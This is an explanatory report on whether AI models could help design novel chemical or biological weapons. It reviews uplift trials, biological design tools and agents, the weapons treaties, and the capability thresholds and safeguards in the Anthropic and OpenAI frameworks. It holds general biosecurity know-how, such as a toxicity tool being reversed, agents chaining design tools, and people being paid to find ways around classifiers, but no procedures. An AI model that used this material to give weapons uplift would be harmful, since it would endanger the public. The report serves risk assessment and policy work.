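# Restricting AI models that could help design new weapons of mass destruction: where to set the threshold and how much procedure to fix in advance

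## What does it mean for an AI model to help design a new weapon of mass destruction?

Weapons of mass destruction can kill or injure very large numbers of people at once. They are usually grouped into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Chemical weapons harm people with toxic substances. Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms or toxins from living things. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and nuclear weapons get their force from splitting or fusing atoms.

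AI models became relevant to weapons of mass destruction once they had enough scientific knowledge to be useful in a laboratory. In 2025, several large developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts. A separate worry is that a capable team could use a model to design a chemical or biological weapon nobody has ever made. Companies and legislators are now deciding whether that worry justifies restricting frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Specialists still disagree about how to measure the danger.

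### Copying a known weapon and designing a new one

A known weapon is one that somebody has already built. States ran large chemical and biological programmes in the twentieth century, and parts of that history are public. Anyone copying such a weapon still has hard work to do, but knows that the weapon can be built. A novel weapon is one that its makers must design themselves. They cannot be sure that any candidate will behave as they intend, so they must make and discard candidates until one works.

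They might gain surprise, because vaccines, antidotes, detectors and control lists exist for threats that somebody has already identified. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, for example, screen orders for sequences of concern. Rivera (2025) argues in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* that they need to keep updating this screening because an AI-generated sequence may not resemble anything on record.

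The two cases also involve different people. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out how it handles catastrophic risks in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For known weapons, the company worries about models helping people with a basic scientific education. For novel weapons, it worries about models helping a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

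In practice, the line between old and new weapons is less clear. An altered natural toxin is partly old and partly new, and AI tools can already generate designs for such toxins.

### The work between an idea and a weapon

In outline, the work has four stages. A team designs a harmful substance or organism, then produces it. Next it tests whether the product behaves as the design predicted and keeps its properties in storage. Finally, it has to deliver the product to its victims in a form that still works. A failed test sends the team back to the design stage.

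Each stage has required people who are hard to find. Designers need to understand why one molecule or organism does harm and a close relative does not. Production depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and rarely write down, so one laboratory can succeed and another fail with the same written procedure. Testing requires judgement about what a failure means, and a covert team cannot ask outsiders. Delivery draws largely on another discipline, so a biologist who managed the earlier stages may be a beginner at it. A team needs all of these skills, and any specialist it approaches may refuse or go to the police.

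Specialists disagree about how much of the obstacle is expertise. Anthropic names scarce expertise as the main barrier to novel weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relays the view of some experts who instead stress equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures. Those experts are talking about novices, though, and a well-funded team has less trouble with equipment. The disagreement matters for policy because a model can supply knowledge but not controlled materials, and it can only partly make up for a beginner's lack of practical skill.

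### Uplift, with an invented example

Uplift is how much better a person or team does a task with a model than with only their other resources. Suppose two teams have the same training, budget and laboratory, and both try to carry a harmless stand-in project through the four stages. Team A has textbooks, journals and the internet. Team B has all of that and an AI model. The chances of success below are made up, and the last row multiplies the four above it, which is correct only if the stages are independent.

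| Stage | Team A, without the model | Team B, with the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 10% | 80% |
| Production | 50% | 50% |
| Testing | 50% | 50% |
| Delivery | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 1.25% | 10% |

Although the model helped at only one stage, Team B is eight times as likely to finish. It still has a 90% chance of failing. Both figures are correct, but people will quote the first to stress the danger or the second to play it down.

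The same model can provide different amounts of uplift in different settings. If Team A recruits a specialist who raises its design chance to 80%, the gap between the teams disappears. If neither team can obtain an essential material, the chance of production falls to zero for both and the model adds nothing. If Team A can use last year's model, which already raises its design chance to 60%, its overall chance is 7.5% and the new model's advantage looks modest.

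A claim about uplift means little without a stated baseline. Researchers often compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. The baseline for Anthropic's novel weapons threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline has an advantage over one that includes every model already on the market. With a moving baseline, each release could add a little uplift, be judged harmless, and become part of the baseline for the next.

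The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that studying actual weapons work could break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often have people carry out similar but harmless procedures, and infer from the results how much a model would help with real weapons work.

### General-purpose models, biological design tools and AI agents

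This debate concerns two kinds of AI system. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained mainly on text, code and images. It can explain a paper, plan an experiment or suggest why one went wrong, in ordinary language. A biological design tool is a specialised model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to propose new molecules or sequences. Academic groups build many of these tools for purposes such as developing medicines, vaccines and materials. Some of the tools can design molecules that do not occur in nature.

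A design tool produces a file, and many designs fail when somebody makes them. For this reason, Rivera recounts, several protein designers argued at a workshop in January 2025 that a design becomes a hazard only when somebody turns it into physical material. Rivera grants that this is true now but doubts that it will last. Better tools would produce designs that need less testing, and catching a threat at the design stage is more effective than catching it after someone has built it. Researchers have already used a biological model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, although it infects bacteria and not people.

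For now, design tools are hard to use. The user has to know which tool suits the problem, prepare the inputs, write scripts and interpret technical output. This difficulty has itself been a barrier to misuse, and in some cases nearly the only one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so anyone could download them.

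An AI agent can make software tools much less awkward to use. An agent is a general-purpose model with added planning, memory and access to other software, which lets it carry out long tasks with little supervision. The user states an aim in plain language, and the agent picks a tool, runs it, reads the result and passes it to the next tool. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include developers of frontier models, distinguishes two effects. Agents may lower the barriers to entry, so that more people can use abilities that already exist. They may also raise the ceiling of harm, so that experts can do things they couldn't do before. Novel weapons mostly involve the second effect.

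The brief describes its findings as preliminary and relies more on experts' judgement than on measurement. There is little research so far on how much easier a conversational interface makes these tools to use, or on whether it helps beginners more than trained scientists. But whatever the size of the effect, a tester who examines only the model or only the tool can miss what the two do together.

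### Why the debate is mostly about biology

Knowledge is only a small part of what a builder needs for a nuclear weapon. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) lists the other requirements as fissile material, precision manufacturing, delivery systems, testing, and command and control. In the terms of the table, the chance at the production stage is close to zero for anyone without a state's backing, and a better design barely raises it. Governments also keep the details of warhead design secret, so public training text contains little of that material. Radiological weapons need hardly any design, and the difficulty is in obtaining and handling the radioactive material.

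AI is still relevant to nuclear risk. Shaw and colleagues think it could eventually help technically advanced countries get past particular bottlenecks, help existing nuclear powers refine their warheads, or help attackers find weak points in civilian nuclear plants. They also worry about AI in the systems leaders use to interpret warnings of an attack. Most of these dangers involve governments, and a rule on what a company may offer to the public would do little to reduce them.

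Biology is different in nearly every respect. Organisms reproduce, so a small amount can matter. Most of the equipment is also used in ordinary medicine and research. Design tools exist and are improving, and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, make it easier to turn a digital design into a physical sample. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, which warned that AI's growing ability in tasks such as pathogen design lowers the expertise that misuse requires. This warning is expert opinion rather than a measurement. Shaw and colleagues share the concern but caution that engineering a pandemic would not be easy.

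Chemical weapons are an intermediate case. AI can propose toxic molecules too. In one early demonstration, researchers took a tool meant to make molecules less toxic and had it do the reverse. But a chemical does not multiply, so an attacker who wants more victims has to make and move more of it. Testers have also given chemical risks less attention than biological ones, which may partly explain why biology is so prominent in the debate.

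### What the two weapons conventions forbid

Two treaties already outlaw these weapons, including new ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, 189 states have joined. They promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons or help anyone else do so, and they must take whatever national measures are necessary to prevent such work on their territory. Article I, as reprinted by the National Academies, covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes a virus first suggested by a computer.

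The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reaches the same result by defining weapons by their purpose. Article II counts toxic chemicals as weapons unless they serve permitted purposes, such as medicine or industry, in types and quantities that fit those purposes. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), explains that a chemical intended as a weapon is a chemical weapon even if it appears on no list. The lists, known as schedules, identify chemicals for verification. A newly designed substance may fall outside all of them. The ban still applies to it from the start, but inspectors have no particular reason to look for it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no effective verification mechanism.

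Both treaties place obligations on governments, which must then bind their own citizens and companies through national law. Neither mentions AI models or defines "develop", so it is unclear when a design on a computer becomes forbidden development, and even less clear what duties a company has if its model could produce such a design.

The treaty bodies have begun to discuss AI. In March, OPCW (2026) published a report on AI by a working group of its scientific advisers. According to CBW Events (2026), which covers the meetings in Geneva, a working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention is to report to a review conference in 2027. Its chair opened a session in August by pointing to the use of AI to design viruses not seen in nature. Agreement may be slow. At the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed every reference to AI from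 the draft final document and still failed to reach consensus.

### The two questions in dispute

The weapons are already illegal, but the treaties don't cover AI models, so the debate has moved to restricting the models themselves. One question is how capable a model must be before it is restricted. A model that could help with a weapon can also help with vaccines and drugs, so a low threshold deprives many honest researchers of a useful tool, while a high one may take effect only after the ability has spread. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, point out that developers may be the first to notice a new ability but need weapons experts to judge whether it creates a concrete risk. They want a standing forum where developers and weapons experts would decide together.

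The other question is how much of the procedure to make binding in advance: who tests a model, who audits the tests, who must receive the results and who reviews the decision. Shaw and colleagues favour acting early, because restraint becomes harder once a developer has released a capability and others have built on it. The main reason for hesitation is in Anthropic's policy, where the company writes that it cannot yet give highly specific advance detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. According to the change log in Anthropic (2026), the company revised its definition of the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, three months after the policy's last complete rewrite. The two questions can be answered separately. A legislator could start restrictions at a low level of ability and leave the tests open to revision, or set the threshold high and fix every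 step of the procedure in statute.

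## How close are current models to being able to do it?

Nobody has publicly shown an AI model taking a team from an idea to a working novel weapon, and nobody has run an experiment that could rule it out. Researchers have mostly studied beginners following established procedures, because beginners are easier to recruit than experts and an established procedure has a known right answer. A novel weapon would involve experts working on a problem with no known answer. The evidence about experts is thinner, and much of it comes from the companies that sell the models.

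### Beginners in a laboratory

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest laboratory trial to date (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience and were given eight weeks to attempt five tasks, working alone in four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges.

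The participants got no instruction apart from safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models. They had to find a procedure, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

Three of the five tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) represent the core of the work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 people without it. Active Site's own summary of the study, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, also gives a success rate for each task.

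| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The numbers in the last row are too small to support a firm conclusion. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of people without AI and 40% of people with it would finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

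The researchers also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and even a lower chance of success, though they put the probability that AI helps at about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

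AI helped most clearly with growing cells. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks, so this partial progress might turn into success with more time.

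Even so, the result surprised specialists. A panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, one of the people who ran the trial writes that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

### Why AI helped them so little

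Tacit knowledge is probably part of the explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Many participants also made limited use of the tools they had. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, although participants who uploaded more images or used the models more were no better at growing cells.

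The models' advice was also often wrong. Participants had to pick the right fragments and reagents to assemble DNA, and the models frequently gave them incorrect sequences. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but were about equally likely to request the correct ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, and RAND, a policy research institute, later analysed the participants' transcripts. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, the frequent incorrect advice they found suggested that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

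A better model cannot give a beginner manual skill, but it can avoid supplying the wrong sequence. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's result may already be out of date, since the models it tested are more than a year old.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, because their participants had no software that combined a general-purpose model with specialised biology tools and may have been poor at getting help from the models they did have. In other ways, the work was easier than it would be for an attacker, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the trial, and the researchers consulted it on parts of the design but did not give it control.

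### Beginners at a computer

AI seems to help beginners much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems from eight sets of test questions. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had a technical education and could program but were new to biology, and most did a single coding task, either with AI or without it. The models were of roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

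Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The researchers' headline figure of 4.16 (95% range 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) with and without AI. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is closer to 3.5.

On a test of practical virology questions, beginners scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Beginners with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The comparison probably favors the beginners, because the study was designed to give them ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Almost 90% of the people with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

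The models often scored higher alone than beginners did when using them. On one molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, while beginners using them scored 25%. So a beginner's score is a poor measure of how much a model could help someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

One problem, a virology design challenge, resembled work on a novel weapon more than the others did, and AI did not help participants with it. They scored 0.58 out of 1 without AI and 0.53 with it, a difference too small to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues suspect they removed AI's advantage by giving everyone the key scientific paper, so that nobody needed help finding it. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to answer. One flawed task is weak evidence, but it is still a reason not to quote the fourfold figure as a measure of how much AI helps with design.

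### Trained scientists

A trained scientist can spot a wrong answer and knows what to ask next, so the same model may help an expert more than a beginner. OpenAI found weak evidence of this in 2024, when it tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students who were planning biological work. The experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but the effect was not statistically significant.

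Anthropic has since run trials with much stronger models and reported them in its system cards, the documents a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. In 2025, PhD-level biologists who had Claude Opus 4.5 did almost twice as well on a virology planning task as those with only the internet. In a trial with 33 such biologists, reported in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those without it scored 0.37. The assessors did not consider even the best plans fully viable. These are large gains for people who already know the field, but the participants only wrote plans, and nobody tried to carry them out.

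Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It wrote in the system card that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. Both conclusions can be true, because a model might save a capable team a great deal of time on work it would have managed anyway and still not replace the world-leading specialist the team would need for a new design. However, there is no sharp line between these two kinds of help, and Anthropic was judging its own product.

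There is also some evidence from physical experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes that made a molecular cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. Cloning here means assembling and copying DNA, the one task in the table above at which beginners with AI did slightly worse than beginners without it. The contrast fits the idea that a model's value depends heavily on who is using it. But the figure is OpenAI's own, and it describes the efficiency of one well-understood procedure. It does not measure how much sooner a team would finish a whole project, so it does not show a 79-fold uplift.

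Current models also still appear weak in some areas of laboratory work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), published in August, tested nine models on planning and modifying real laboratory procedures. The models did comparatively well at working out what conclusion the experimental evidence supported. They did worse when the answer depended on tacit knowledge or on an expert's sense of which approach was most likely to succeed. This may explain their lower scores on troubleshooting and adapting procedures, both of which a team trying to make something new would do a lot.

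### Design tools and the agents that run them

The clearest demonstration that AI can design something new in biology comes from a specialised biological design tool. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used it to write complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and some of these genomes produced working viruses in the laboratory. A few years ago it was unclear whether a model could write a whole genome that functioned.

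This result is still far from a weapon. The scientists could safely test their designs on bacteria, but someone designing a virus to harm humans would have no comparable test. The scientists were also specialists with an excellent laboratory, so the experiment shows what the tool can do for experts but provides very little evidence about whether it would make anyone else an expert.

RAND researchers have begun to study how well AI agents can run such tools. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven frontier models, starting with a quiz about which tool suits which job. Many of the agents scored around 80% when the question named a function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse when the question described a realistic project and left them to work out what it required. Some models refused the riskier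 questions, but this explains only part of the drop, because models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse.

The researchers then had the agents operate two tools on simple practice tasks. The agents could do this, but most failed some of the time, and their reliability varied with the protein involved. Many failures came from mishandled data or from mistakes in working unsupervised. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably improve the results. Lee and colleagues conclude that even a user with deep knowledge might struggle to predict what instructions an agent needs.

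These look more like general weaknesses of AI agents than gaps in biological knowledge, and developers are working hard to fix those weaknesses for commercial reasons. An expert may not need a reliable agent anyway, because someone who can recognise a failed run can discard it and start another. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes a similar argument and describes how agents let expert users test and revise far more designs than before. People still do most of the physical work, so a team with a thousand designs has to choose a few to make.

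### Why biologists disagree

Kevin Esvelt, an evolutionary engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the biologists most worried about this, published a statement in September asking his colleagues not to assert casually that nothing biological could bring down civilisation. The writer of the blog Noahpinion, who shares his concern, quotes it at length. Esvelt accepts that most biological designs fail and that AI models cannot yet produce the weapons he has in mind, but he argues that an attacker with enough designs needs only a few to work.

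To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a team has a thousand designs, each with an independent 0.1% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 63%. If each design has a one-in-a-million chance instead, that chance falls to 0.1%. Much of the dispute is about which of these success rates per design is closer to the truth. Nobody has measured the rate for viruses that infect people, and no responsible laboratory would try.

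Esvelt also writes that he has already learned from an AI model about a new form of biological weapon that he had not realised was possible. He thinks this required no special creativity, only knowledge of several subfields that perhaps no single person has mastered. The claim deserves attention because of who is making it, but others cannot check it without learning the idea, which he has good reason not to publish. The claim also concerns an idea, which is only the beginning of the design stage.

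An earlier experiment by Esvelt, published in 2025, had less alarming results. He asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological threat. Those who used an AI model did slightly worse than the others, although the difference was not statistically significant, and false statements from the model misled some of them. Esvelt may have got more out of a model because he could tell good ideas from bad ones. Newer models may also be better.

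Sceptics argue that a lack of data holds models back, because biology, unlike mathematics, needs experiments to confirm that something works, and models trained on small amounts of biological data soon stop improving. Ramez Naam, a futurist who has debated the subject with the writer of Noahpinion, believes that a virus capable of ending civilisation is too difficult to make, even with AI. The protein designers who think a design becomes hazardous only when somebody makes it partly share this outlook. Those who are more worried reply that published data may contain far more than people have extracted so far, and that AI companies are now buying biological data in bulk and acquiring robotic laboratories to generate more. These points don't show that the missing data can be obtained cheaply or soon, but they do make it risky to assume that today's limits will last.

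The two sides also disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely on this barrier far too much. They discuss a Norwegian extremist who completed complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and past efforts to write down how to produce contagious viruses. From conversations with three models released in 2024, they conclude that such models can already guide a motivated person through producing a known virus.

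The laboratory trial is some evidence against this conclusion, since beginners gained so little even with newer models and eight weeks to work. But one of its results supports Brent and McKelvey. Researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet 55% of the people with only the internet managed it. Tacit knowledge seems to be a serious obstacle at some steps and a modest one at others. The argument is about known procedures, so it is less informative about a new design.

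### What nobody has measured

No public study has measured how much a late-2026 model helps a team of experts in a real laboratory, even though a threshold for novel weapons is meant to describe that situation. The large laboratory trial ended in August 2025, more than a year before OpenAI and Google announced GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

In the post for METR, the trial's co-author writes that expert studies are much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and work that could be misused needs closer oversight. Organisers must also decide what would count as success in original research, whereas they can check a sample from an established procedure against a known standard. He thinks expert studies are feasible and essential, and that researchers should begin piloting them now.

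Even the beginners' trial took four people more than a year of full-time work and cost $1.9 million. Companies released four frontier models while it ran. The co-author therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, on several models at once, and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. He adds that this makes sense only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after releasing it. Active Site has suggested extending its method to PhD students, chemical synthesis and biological design tools.

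Even a good trial with experts would leave other gaps. Researchers have mostly tested general-purpose models and design tools separately, and the study that combined them used practice tasks with no human expert involved. The public experiments also cover very few of the steps from idea to weapon. Experts have written plans, and beginners have attempted some production steps with materials supplied to them. Nobody has published a measurement of how much AI helps a team obtain those materials covertly, work out why a new design failed, or deliver the finished weapon.

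## Where have AI companies drawn the line, and what happens when a model crosses it?

AI companies set limits on how much their models may help with weapons in safety frameworks, policies that state which dangers a company tests for and what it does when a model becomes capable enough to worry about. They have set these limits although nobody has published a measurement of how much their newest models help experts. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Amazon write their own definitions, so a model that crosses a threshold at one company may not cross one at another.

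### Anthropic's threshold for known weapons

Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The company calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards.

CB-1 covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background (Anthropic's example is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. The weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so being able to help someone poison a single victim would not count.

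Anthropic doesn't put a number on "significantly", and for CB-1 it doesn't name a baseline either. A strict reader could argue that a model crosses the line if it saves a student a few weeks of library research, while a lenient one could wait until most students succeed. This ambiguity now matters less for Anthropic's own models, because the company already applies the CB-1 safeguards to its strongest ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic explains that it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold when it has the necessary safeguards in place.

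Anthropic calls these safeguards its ASL-3 protections (short for AI Safety Level 3). They include classifiers, from which trusted users can get exemptions. The company looks for signs of misuse and pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. It also guards the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. It promises to keep these measures at least as strong, but does not guarantee that they will always stop attackers who keep adapting.

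### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

A model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. In practice, this means a well-resourced team could use the model to do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists".

Anthropic is thinking of teams that real attackers could plausibly assemble, which might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. A student working alone is clearly too weak to count, and a large state programme may be too strong, since it could probably employ the specialists itself.

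The "small number" of specialists could be in the hundreds, so a model would only have to do the job of somebody in the top few hundred. That is a lower bar than "world-leading" might suggest.

"Otherwise" refers to the fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

The weapon has to be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Because chemicals do not multiply, this probably excludes most chemical weapons, even though the threshold explicitly includes them.

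It is harder to tell how much of the work the model must make possible. Anthropic refers to "end-to-end agent design and deployment", where "agent" means a harmful substance or organism, not an AI agent. It lists design, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination, but adds "as relevant".

Suppose a team can handle every stage except design, and a model fills that gap. The policy can be read to mean that the model crosses the line, because the team can now complete every stage, or that it doesn't, because the model has a specialist's ability at only one stage. The first reading fits the wording better, since the sentence is about what the team could do with the model, but the policy doesn't specify which is correct.

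### What Anthropic does when a model crosses CB-2

For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For CB-2, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses, covering the most likely routes to a novel weapon. It will also identify the most worrying routes, draft recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats early, and share them with policymakers.

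The industry-wide recommendation is much stricter. A developer should be able to make a strong argument that its model won't make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. Even well-funded attackers with skilled staff should be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at around the second-highest level on RAND's scale.

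Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard. For CB-1, it expects to satisfy its own recommendation continuously, but it states no such expectation in its plan for CB-2. It attributes the gap between its plans and its recommendations to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

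If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic is not obliged to stop training it or to keep it from customers, though the company writes that it would strongly consider a pause to improve safety. Its conditional commitments to delay development depend on a different threshold, for AI that can automate AI research. Its firmest commitment to outside review applies when a model crosses that second threshold and its risk report has significant redactions.

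If a model crosses only CB-2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision. They must report it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The trust can request an outside review. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

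### Did the 2026 rewording raise the bar?

Anthropic has changed its upper threshold considerably in little more than a year. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. By version 3.1 of its policy, in April 2026, the upper threshold covered significant help to "threat actors", with expert-backed teams as the example. Version 3.3 replaced that wording in May, and version 3.4 kept the new wording.

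| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 | Effect on the bar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of help | Significant help | Replacing scarce expertise | Higher |
| Who gets it | Threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with experts | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Higher where the team already has the expertise |
| Size of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Lower |
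| Baseline | None in the definition | Best AI models of 2023 | Lower than with a baseline that moves |

Anthropic explains the change only briefly in its change log, saying that the new wording should "better track the threat model of concern". In the Opus 4.8 system card, the company calls the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It believes that its earlier arguments that particular models had not crossed the threshold would also hold under the new definition.

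Zvi Mowshowitz rejects that description in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calling the new threshold strictly harder to cross. He objects that Anthropic now treats the lack of a top specialist as the only obstacle that counts, and presumes that nobody could make a novel pathogen without one.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also concludes that the threshold went up, and it identifies a practical problem. Anthropic ran no new trials with human experts on Opus 4.8 because it judged the model no more capable in the relevant ways than Claude Mythos Preview, which had not crossed the older version of the threshold. But Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview on two of the chemical and biological evaluations, and the threshold had changed in the meantime.

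"Strictly" is too strong, because the new wording requires less harm. A model that replaced a specialist for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 would cross the new line but not the old one. For the models likely to arrive first, though, the bar probably rose, because a model will usually be able to speed up experts before it can replace them, and the old wording arguably covered a large speed-up for an expert-backed team.

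Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that it is uncertain how much Opus 4.8 could speed up attackers who already have the expertise. That uncertainty directly affected whether the model crossed the threshold under the old wording, but it mostly doesn't under the new one.

There is still a reasonable case for the change. Almost any good research assistant helps an expert, so "significantly help" was hard to apply consistently. Replacing a specialist also poses a different kind of danger from speeding one up, because it lets new groups attempt something previously out of their reach. But these are reasons for choosing a different threshold, so "revises", the word in Anthropic's own change log, is more accurate than "clarification".

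### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. OpenAI uses the framework to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is far less than the harm described in Anthropic's CB-2.

A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is similar to the group in CB-1. "Counterfactual" assistance means uplift over what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. ChatGPT did not exist then, so nearly everything a modern chatbot adds counts as uplift.

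The definition doesn't specify how many novices must succeed. The blog ailabwatch objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. When a model reaches High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse and stronger security, and the safeguards must be ready before anyone outside the company can use the model.

A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", meaning a new way of causing mass harm. OpenAI's example is a new biological agent comparable to those in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous class, which spread easily and kill many of the people they infect. A model also reaches Critical if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat with no human involvement. This threat can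 be an existing, regulated one.

The definition of Critical has no baseline year. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it tracks only dangers that people could not already cause with existing tools, and again gives 2021 as an example.

If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, which it had not yet done when it published the framework. An internal safety group recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

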